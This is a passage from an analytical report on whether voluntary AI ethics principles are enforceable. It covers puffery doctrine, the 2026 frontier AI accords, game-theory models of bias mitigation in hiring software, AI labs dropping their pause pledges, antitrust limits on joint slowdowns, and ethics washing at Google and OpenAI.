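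The same month, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The order said Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. On that theory, a company that adjusts a tool to narrow the gap between groups could be accused of deceiving its users. In September 2026 Trump named agencies that could deal with misuse of the most advanced AI. The list included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The omission doesn't remove any of the FTC's powers, but it fits the administration's reluctance to treat AI companies' promises as a matter for regulators.

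### Why courts discount codes of ethics

Most AI principles are much less definite than IntelliVision's advertising. Google described an aim when it said in 2018 that it would "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people". American courts call a statement puffery if it is so vague or promotional that no reasonable person would rely on it, and puffery cannot support a claim of deception.

Courts have often applied this doctrine to corporate codes of ethics in investor lawsuits. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, publicly promoted the company's standards of conduct. He resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken them, in part by submitting inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that the company's statements about its ethics had misled investors.

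The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017. It called a code of ethics "inherently aspirational", because such a code says how people should behave and does not imply that everyone always does. Such a statement is hard to prove false. The court also noted that financial regulations required the company to publish its code, so investors could learn little from its existence. If every breach of a code made the code fraudulent, almost any misconduct at a public company could become securities fraud.

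Most of this reasoning would protect a company that had promised to avoid unfair bias, except the point about compulsory publication, since no financial regulation requires a company to publish AI principles. Investors might argue that a company that volunteers such a statement wants them to rely on it, but they would still need to find a false factual claim in it.

Investors sued Signet Jewelers over statements in its code of conduct, which said that the company based employment decisions solely on merit. Women working for its US subsidiary had accused the company of discriminating against them in pay and promotion, and some described sexual harassment by senior managers. In 2018 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the investors' claims on the ground that the code was puffery, because the allegations directly contradicted specific statements in it. Signet paid $240 million in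 2020 to settle the case, which also covered its statements about customer lending. The money went to shareholders and their lawyers, and the women had to pursue their discrimination claims separately.

These cases give companies a reason to keep their principles vague. A court could test a vendor's promise to keep the gap between racial groups within five percentage points, as in the earlier example, but probably not a statement that the vendor "strives for fairness". Defenders of principles want companies to name a metric and publish the result, but under current US law the companies that do so take on the most legal risk.

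### The pledges of 2026

Two recent pledges show whether companies and governments now attach more consequences to breaking voluntary commitments. Neither is mainly about bias, so they are evidence about enforcement rather than fairness.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls and have a separate internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess them, and an independent board committee should receive the reports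 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This is much more specific than a typical AI principle, and it includes the outside scrutiny that critics have asked for since 2018. But it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

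The White House has since added deadlines, under which companies should have their internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown whether a company that misses these deadlines would face repercussions. The deadlines do at least make a breach easier to see, because whether a company has appointed an outside evaluator is a question of fact. A company that falsely told its investors it had appointed one would have trouble calling the statement puffery.

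None of this would help the applicant from group B. Mascellino lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Neither he nor Duball mentions bias or discrimination. Neither Workday nor any other specialist seller of hiring software is among the signatories.

The Dumfries House Principles were published on 4 December 2026, after King Charles III hosted AI leaders at a Scottish country house in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people took part, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse describes several companies as signatories and considers it unclear how far the principles bind them. But Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules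 Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary, with no penalties and no body to check compliance.

None of the ten headline principles mentions bias or discrimination. The closest is that "the benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly", which is even looser than a promise to avoid unfair bias. The more detailed text beneath the headlines may be more useful. It calls for a way to appeal to a person whenever AI plays a part in decisions with very serious effects, and gives examples from health, justice, education and security. Thesis9, which takes this from a Politico report, does not list employment among the examples. If the principle does cover hiring, it would offer applicants an appeal to a person, which they now usually lack, but they would have no way to insist on it.

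Thesis9 makes a reasonable case that such pledges still matter. Campaigners, journalists and politicians can quote the text back at a company whose product denies people a human appeal. That should work fairly well for such a visible failure, but much less well for a biased ranking, which people outside the company may never detect.

### Is the guideline at fault?

Defenders of ethical guidelines agree that a guideline on its own carries no penalties, but they deny that this is a defect. A guideline sets out what people should do, and enforcement is a separate job for companies, standards bodies or the state. On this view, blaming the guideline for missing penalties would be like blaming a building standard for the absence of inspectors. Lawmakers can pass a statute that leaves the details to guidelines, or a standards body can turn a guideline into a technical standard that regulators later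 rely on.

The defenders' examples include the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European Union requirements on matters such as health, safety and the environment. For many products, the manufacturer does the assessment and applies the mark itself. The defenders take this as evidence that companies can do some of the enforcement, though they accept that this depends partly on good faith. Companies also certify their own compliance with many international standards.

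The CE mark is a good example of self-certification, but it is not voluntary. EU law requires it on certain products, and national authorities can withdraw non-compliant products from the market and penalise the manufacturer. Many riskier products, including a large share of medical devices, also need an outside assessment. The manufacturer does the routine checking because the law makes it responsible for the result. The example therefore supports guidelines backed by binding law, which most critics of AI principles would also accept.

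The defenders' other proposal requires no new statute. A company could make a legally binding declaration that it follows a particular guideline, and be liable if it does not. This would remove the puffery problem if the guideline were specific enough for a court to apply. For example, the hiring vendor could guarantee the five-percentage-point limit in its contracts and give rejected applicants the right to enforce it. Ali also sees contracts with vendors as a way to narrow the gap between AI principles and enforceable law.

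Vendors have always been free to offer such terms, but a vendor that accepted liability for bias would take on a cost that its competitors could leave with their customers. An employer with enough bargaining power might insist on them. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

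## Does competition punish a company that spends money on reducing bias?

A vendor that guarantees the fairness of its hiring tool has to pay for testing, better data and possibly legal claims, while its rivals can avoid these costs. Critics of AI principles infer that competition will weaken any voluntary promise that costs money. That follows only if spending on fairness puts a firm at a disadvantage, which depends largely on who suffers from the bias and how much it costs to reduce.

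### Two vendors and their profits

Two hypothetical rival vendors each decide whether to pay for mitigation, meaning work that reduces bias in their tools. The table gives invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two markets.

| | Bias hurts the vendors' own sales | Bias hurts only outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor mitigates | 6 each | 10 each |
| Both mitigate | 8 each | 8 each |
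| Only one mitigates | 5 for that vendor, 10 for its rival | 5 for that vendor, 12 for its rival |

In the market where bias hurts sales, scandals make employers less willing to buy any hiring software, so both vendors earn more if both reduce bias than if neither does. But each vendor earns more by doing nothing, whatever its rival does. If the rival reduces bias, a vendor earns 10 by doing nothing and 8 by reducing bias too. If the rival does nothing, the vendor earns 6 by doing nothing and 5 by reducing bias alone. Both therefore do nothing and earn 6 each, although each could have earned 8 if both had reduced bias. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

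An enforceable industry agreement solves this problem. Both vendors would want to sign, and a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the agreement would remove the incentive to cheat. They may not need a formal penalty if they compete every year and can see whether the other is mitigating bias. A vendor that cheats gains 2 this year, but its rival then stops mitigating too, and the cheater earns 6 instead of 8 in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if the vendor values each year's profit at least half as much as the profit of the year before.

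In the other market, employers are indifferent to bias, and the harm falls on rejected applicants. Economists call this an externality because the applicants are outside the transaction. Mitigation only costs the vendors money, since each earns 10 if neither mitigates and 8 if both do. They have no reason to sign an agreement to mitigate, and if they had signed one, both would earn more after it collapsed.

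Suppose each biased tool costs applicants $5 million a year in lost wages. If both vendors mitigate, applicants gain $10 million and the vendors lose $4 million, so society is better off, but the vendors will not do so voluntarily. If an outside authority imposed an expected penalty of more than $5 million, mitigation would be the better choice for each vendor whatever its rival did. If the authority caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million.

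Hiring software looks more like the market where bias hurts outsiders, since rejected applicants are not the vendor's customers. The employer has some reason to avoid bias, because it may miss good people or face a discrimination claim. But an employer with far more good applicants than vacancies can reject many of them without noticing. The worse version of the tool described earlier missed 120 of the 200 qualified people in group B, yet 80% of its picks were qualified, so an employer with 50 jobs to fill would have had little reason to complain.

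Makers of some other products lose sales if they ignore bias. For example, people whose accents confuse a voice assistant can buy another one. A scandal could also damage trust in hiring software generally and bring that market closer to a collective-action problem, though biased rankings seldom become public.

### Meeting the requirement and stopping there

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why vendors might document their systems carefully but do little to prevent harm. In the model, a vendor chooses how open its system is to checking and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer, here the employer, buys the system only if it meets a minimum standard of openness, such as providing the paperwork a purchasing department demands. After the purchase, the employer decides how closely to monitor the system. The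 vendor pays a penalty only if harm occurs and somebody has evidence of it.

Greater openness helps the vendor until it reaches the minimum. Beyond that point it wins no more sales, costs more and makes evidence of harm easier to find, so the vendor stops. It then chooses its level of mitigation, e\*, according to this equation:

e\* = min{θ, (λF/kₑ) × [H + Δ]}

Here θ is the probability of harm without mitigation, and each unit of mitigation lowers that probability by the same amount. The penalty is λF, and kₑ measures how quickly mitigation becomes expensive. H is the vendor's exposure to ordinary evidence, which comes from its own documents and the employer's monitoring, and Δ is its exposure to independent audits that it cannot control. The vendor mitigates more when the penalty is large or evidence is easy to find, and less when mitigation is expensive. "Min" means the vendor stops once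 it has removed all the risk.

The exposure to ordinary evidence is:

H = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm)

In this formula, t is the required openness, m is the employer's monitoring, and α and β are how strong each is as a source of evidence. Monitoring matters partly because an employer monitors less when its vendor mitigates more, which gives the vendor a further reason to mitigate.

Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces bias less than would be best for society. Lock-in makes this worse, because an employer that has built its recruitment around one vendor's software cannot credibly threaten to leave. Evidence of a problem is then less useful to the employer, so it monitors the vendor less.

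Their worked example sets the initial probability of harm at 0.6, the required openness at 0.2, and the penalty, costs and other constants at 1.

| | Switching cost | Independent audit | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and an audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

With high lock-in, the employer's monitoring is only 0.03. H is then 1 − exp(−0.23)/1.03, or about 0.23, which leaves 0.37 of the original 0.6. Easier switching reduces the harm by about a quarter. The audit removes the rest, and would have removed all of the harm even without easier switching. Burnat and Davidson's appendix shows that an audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to do this in this example at any switching cost.

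If λF is zero, the vendor does no mitigation and the probability of harm stays at 0.6. An audit makes no difference, because the equation multiplies the audit term by zero. This result expresses the critique that voluntary principles are toothless. It also creates a difficulty for Munn's proposal to move money from principles to auditing, since an audit without consequences achieves nothing in this model. Burnat and Davidson consider adding compulsory incident reports and liability for the harm itself, both of which raise mitigation by making harm expensive for the vendor.

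The prediction follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The vendor cares only about money, and it earns the same revenue whether or not its tool is fair, as long as it meets the minimum for openness. Burnat and Davidson leave the effects of reputation over repeated dealings to later work. If the penalty included customers lost after a scandal, the vendor would do some mitigation without any law. The numbers are illustrative, and the cost of mitigation is an assumption.

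The model also has only one vendor, so it can't show a careful company losing business to a careless one. It gives some support to the opposite view, because the vendor does less to prevent harm when it faces too little competition after the sale, and harm falls when customers can switch more easily.

### What a fairer tool costs

How much accuracy a tool loses when a company reduces its bias depends heavily on which fairness metric it has to pass. Making the earlier hiring tool meet the four-fifths rule would have meant picking many more unqualified applicants, but repairing its worse version would not have reduced accuracy at all.

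By some estimates, reducing bias makes an algorithm substantially worse at its main task. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to compare rules for deciding which defendants to hold before trial. Every rule detained 30% of defendants. Detaining equal shares of black and white defendants raised estimated violent crime by 9% compared with a rule that aimed only to prevent violent crime. Equalising false positive rates raised it by 7%.

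*Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy from reducing bias. It covers programmes that could help only a limited number of people, including mental-health outreach for people who had been in jail and support for students at risk of dropping out. A model scored everyone, and the programme helped those with the highest scores. The researchers set a different cutoff for each group so that the programme reached the same share of the people who needed help in every group. This hardly changed the share of places that went to people who needed them.

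One explanation is that many people near a cutoff have almost the same chance of needing help, so swapping a few of them changes the mix of groups selected with little effect on the number of correct choices. The result should in principle also apply to hiring when recruiters have many similar applicants.

But a US vendor cannot lawfully copy the method. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, sex, religion or national origin. A vendor would have to reduce the gap in another way, for example by dropping a misleading input or choosing a better definition of a good employee.

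Later research suggests that vendors can often reduce bias without losing accuracy. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) draws on the finding that developers can usually build many models for the same task that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups. A developer who trains several and compares them may find one with a smaller gap between groups. The main expense is the search, which a vendor can automate.

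*Hiring as Exploration*, a 2020 paper by Li, Raymond and Bergman, is closer to the report's example. They tested ways of screening CVs on recruitment data from a large US company. A standard model, trained to prefer applicants like those who had succeeded before, raised the share of interviewed candidates who were hired but selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. Another model gave extra credit to applicants from backgrounds it had little data on, because the company would learn more by interviewing them. It selected a better and more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters had.

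Despite these results, some methods of reducing bias make a model's predictions worse. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen et al., 2023) tested 17 methods on eight decision tasks. The methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. In a quarter of cases, they made both worse. A statistically significant loss can be small, but a vendor that applies a standard fix without testing it could easily waste its money.

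Besides any loss of accuracy, a company that reduces bias has to pay for staff, data and outside checks. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed rules for high-risk AI would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these are about 5% to 9% of the system's price. This is a forecast, and it also covers security, record-keeping and human oversight, so the share due to bias should be smaller. A vendor that had to collect new data on job performance could spend much more.

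There is little evidence that fairness is ruinously expensive. A vendor can often remove a large, avoidable disparity cheaply. Equalising outcomes between groups whose measured qualifications differ would come at a serious cost, but the vague promises described earlier do not clearly commit a vendor to that.

### What buyers reward

Even a cheap improvement puts a vendor at a disadvantage if customers will not pay for it. Gary Becker, however, argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that an employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice loses money, because competitors can hire them. By the same reasoning, if a biased tool overlooks qualified people, employers should do better with a less biased one, which gives them a reason to pay for it.

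Some evidence from human recruiters suggests that competition punishes companies that discriminate. In 2004, researchers in New York sent matched pairs of applicants to employers to see which employers discriminated by race. Devah Pager's *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016) reports that 36% of the firms that discriminated had closed by 2010, compared with 17% of the others. The sample was small, and the firms that discriminated may also have been badly run in other ways. Even if discrimination contributed to the closures, many of the firms that discriminated were still open six years later.

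Employers show some interest in buying fair tools. In 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies including Walmart, General Motors and IBM, published 55 questions for members to ask vendors of recruitment and personnel software, about topics such as training data and bias testing. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan et al., 2020) examined the public claims of 18 vendors and found that many promoted their tools as a way to reduce bias but disclosed little about how they tested this.

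But buyers can reward a claim they cannot check. IntelliVision presumably advertised its facial recognition as free of bias because it thought customers would like this, whether or not they could test it. If an employer cannot tell a vendor that has worked to reduce bias from one that only says it has, it will not pay the first vendor more. The questionnaire could help if employers ask for evidence and reject bad answers. Otherwise it becomes another visible requirement of the kind in Burnat and Davidson's model.

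The public may not apply much pressure either. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) reports eight studies of reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less angry when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they were less inclined to attribute the algorithm's discrimination to prejudice. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. The studies measured reactions to described cases, not purchases, but they suggest that reducing algorithmic bias improves a company's reputation less than defenders of principles might hope.

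Most spending on reducing bias probably doesn't hurt a company much against its competitors, but it doesn't reliably help either. The lack of a reliable benefit is enough to explain why a vendor might neglect cheap mitigation. A manager with a limited budget will choose features that customers can see over fairness testing, even when the testing would cost less.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

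The developers of the most capable AI models have provided a real-world test of whether companies keep costly promises under competition, although the promises concerned a risk other than bias. Several had pledged to pause development if their models became too dangerous for their existing safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

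The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the institute's seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share those concerns. A different panel might therefore have given higher grades than the C+ that put Anthropic first. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers who release their models openly. The reviewers' opinions matter less to the finding about pledges, because readers can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

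Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company removed that commitment in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason: if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have adequate safeguards and its own fall short. OpenAI had added a similar condition in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

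A company in the collective-action market above would reasonably make the same conditional promise to pay for safety if its rivals do too. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. Companies that wanted only to maximize profits would have little reason to ask for this.

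In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition: tests that could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, a political climate opposed to regulation, and future safeguards that no company might be able to manage alone. It also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A company that wants to escape an expensive promise has a motive to blame its rivals, so its account needs some support from other sources.

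Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* offers some evidence that competition strains voluntary commitments, though Gallagher is a critic of the companies and relies mostly on statements by their own staff. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A hiring vendor that had promised to keep racial gaps within five percentage points would be similarly tempted to declare that it had met its target, and could easily do so by choosing a favorable way to measure the gap.

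Companies have also borne costs without waiting for rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so at reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. These companies abandoned the promise that could have lost them their place in the market, but kept some less expensive ones.

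Most work on bias resembles the promises that are cheaper to keep. A vendor can usually test and retrain a hiring tool while still selling the existing version, whereas a developer that pauses may fall behind for good. The retreat is therefore fairly weak evidence that competition would force a vendor to abandon fairness work. But bias is the harder case in another respect. An AI catastrophe would harm developers and their staff along with everyone else, so they have a reason to want a common rule, while a vendor can profit from a biased hiring tool for years.

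*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looked for the effects of competition inside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company's ethics teams and review procedures remain in place but lose influence over decisions. The study compared policies, public statements and press reports on five points, including whether ethics staff could delay a product and what happened when someone raised a concern. Frimpong concluded that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited authority, and that pressure to release products quickly made this worse.

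The pattern is plausible, but the study cannot show that competition caused it. Frimpong chose companies already known for both controversy and intense competition, and did not compare them with a calmer one. One researcher interpreted all the documents, without interviews or internal records. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an example of the same risk, so it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against the theory. The timing is also a problem, because the best-known events at Google, the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release set off the race that the study emphasises.

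### When rivals agree on a standard

If companies are in a collective-action problem, they need a way to cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, courts and regulators normally push companies to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak for AI, and competition could then lead companies to invest too little in safety. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates and lose little when a partner cheats. The paper suggests joint research and more outside oversight to improve those conditions.

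Trust alone may not be enough for a promise that costs a great deal, but enforceable agreements between competitors raise antitrust problems. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains these problems under the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels. A company that pauses AI development by itself doesn't violate the relevant section, which applies only to agreements. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they generally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. The features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

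An appeal to public safety might not save an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this.

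On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to each company slowing down on its own. As evidence that the coordination had begun earlier, they cite the July statement by AI employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

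Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican politicians have been hostile to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who wrote separately in the IntelliVision case, questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an exemption. The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep competitors out), according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

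An antitrust exemption may matter less than this dispute implies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A joint slowdown is harder to classify, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether the law should treat one as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

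Hiring vendors would face less antitrust risk than companies planning a pause, because they could agree on a common test for bias and publish the results without limiting how much software anyone sold. US courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards, and Congress confirmed in 2004 that they should do so in cases against the organisations that write them. The legal risk increases if vendors use a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused to approve its product, along with gas companies that would not supply fuel to unapproved burners. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. A fairness seal would need objective tests run by someone other than the vendors, and employers would need to decide for themselves whether to require it.

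Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for not having a shared test for bias in hiring tools. Vendors may not want a strict one, because the people who would benefit are not their customers. Companies in that position can also cooperate to keep standards low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement.

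## Do companies use principles for public relations, or bend them to suit themselves?

A vendor with little commercial reason to reduce bias may still have good reasons to talk about fairness. Customers like to hear it, and legislators may hold back if an industry seems to be dealing with a problem itself. Critics call such talk ethics washing when practice does not change to match, but they use the term for three accusations: that companies publish principles to improve their image, that they use principles to fend off binding law, and that they reinterpret or rewrite principles that become inconvenient.

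Each accusation needs its own evidence. A critic who thinks the hiring vendor cares only about its image must compare what it advertises with what it does. To support the accusation about law, the critic must find out what the vendor has asked legislators for. The accusation of rewriting is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two dated versions of a text. One accusation may also be true of a vendor when the others are not. The vendor could publish a fairness principle purely as advertising and never lobby anyone, or it could test carefully for bias and still oppose a law it thinks is badly drafted.

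### From greenwashing to ethics washing

The idea comes from greenwashing, a word the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986. He was complaining about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, when the hotels mainly wanted to save on laundry. Some writers call the AI version machinewashing.

Companies can mislead people about fairness in much the same ways they can about the environment. They can make vague or exaggerated claims, display a reassuring label, or leave out bad results. They can set up a project that looks impressive but changes nothing, or lobby against the kind of rule their advertising seems to support. The vendor described earlier, which reported only the reliability of its picks while its tool missed 60% of the qualified people in group B, would be misleading people without saying anything false.

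Outsiders will usually find it harder to catch a company exaggerating its fairness than its environmental record, because a biased ranking, unlike an oil spill, isn't visible to them. A vendor can also change its software overnight, so the version a critic tested may no longer exist. The FTC has published guides on environmental claims since 1992 but has no comparable guide for claims that software is unbiased.

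Wagner, who in 2018 called ethics the new industry self-regulation, was mainly worried about law. Elettra Bietti, in *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020), agrees that companies use the language of ethics to serve themselves, but warns against "ethics bashing", which means treating ethics as nothing more than advisory boards and public relations, and so dismissing moral philosophy along with them. This would leave critics worse off, because people who want a law against biased hiring tools still have to explain why a gap between groups is unjust and which gaps matter most. Those are ethical questions whether or not companies have abused the word.

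### Google's nine-day council

The best-known example of alleged ethics washing is a Google advisory council that never met. Kent Walker (2019), who was in charge of Google's global affairs, announced it on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight outside members were to advise Google on hard questions arising under its AI principles, including fairness in machine learning. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

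James's appointment caused an outcry over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google cancelled the whole council. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that the agenda would have covered the ways algorithms produce disparate outcomes.

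The collapse itself is poor evidence of ethics washing, because a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have chosen eight people nobody objected to. James's presence suggests that Google wanted conservatives to feel represented. That is also a concern about image, but a company can reasonably want a diverse panel for other reasons too.

The plan for the council is better evidence. Its members were to be unpaid, meet once a quarter and only make recommendations, which Google's engineers would have been free to ignore. The company could have released a product even if the council had found it biased. De Laat, who looked at the arrangements of 24 companies in early 2021, found that Google still had no outside ethics council, and neither did Microsoft or IBM.

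### How to recognise a serious ethics office

Many AI companies have an internal ethics office, and outsiders can use organisation theory to test whether it matters. In 1971 David Hickson and colleagues argued that a department's power comes from how much the rest of the organisation depends on it. On their account, a department has power if it deals with a serious uncertainty, nobody else could easily do its work, and other departments would soon be in trouble without it.

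For the hiring vendor, the uncertainty might be whether a new version of the tool will get its customers sued. An ethics office that understood both discrimination and machine learning would be hard to replace. It would be central to the business if it had to approve every version before sale. Google's council clearly failed this last condition, since no product needed its approval and Google could close it without disrupting anyone's work. Microsoft's arrangements come closer on paper, because its Office of Responsible AI convenes teams to check products against the company's principles and reviews sensitive uses such as facial recognition.

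An outsider can ask a company questions that help show whether its ethics office has real influence or is just for show. Has the office ever refused to approve a product, and did the product then change? Who sets its budget, and can the company dismiss its members? Are former employees free to criticise the company in public? A company that advertises its ethics office has invited such questions, so refusing to answer them is some evidence that the office is for show. This evidence is not conclusive, because a lawyer who expects a discrimination claim will advise the company to say very little about its internal reviews, even if they are good.

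An ethics office may affect a company's decisions, and so pass the test of power, without making the company's conduct match its claims. It may have too few people to check everything the company sells, or managers may bypass it whenever a deadline is close. In the worst case, executives control it and use it to cover up misconduct.

An ethics office also depends on pressure from elsewhere, because other departments need it only if customers, regulators, investors or valuable employees will punish the company for behaving badly. A vendor could appoint excellent people to its ethics office, but if its customers don't care about bias and its state has no relevant law, the rest of the company may have no reason to listen to them.

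### OpenAI's choice of words

A company's public language is easier to study than its internal decisions. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used such a word only once. The article that used these words most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job had "ethics" in the title. By contrast, words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" appeared 386 times.

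OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" or a variant in the body. Such words were more common in its research publications, where 31 of 180 contained one, than on its website. Two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and alignment (making AI do what people intend), which sidelines questions of justice, and they call this significant ethics washing.

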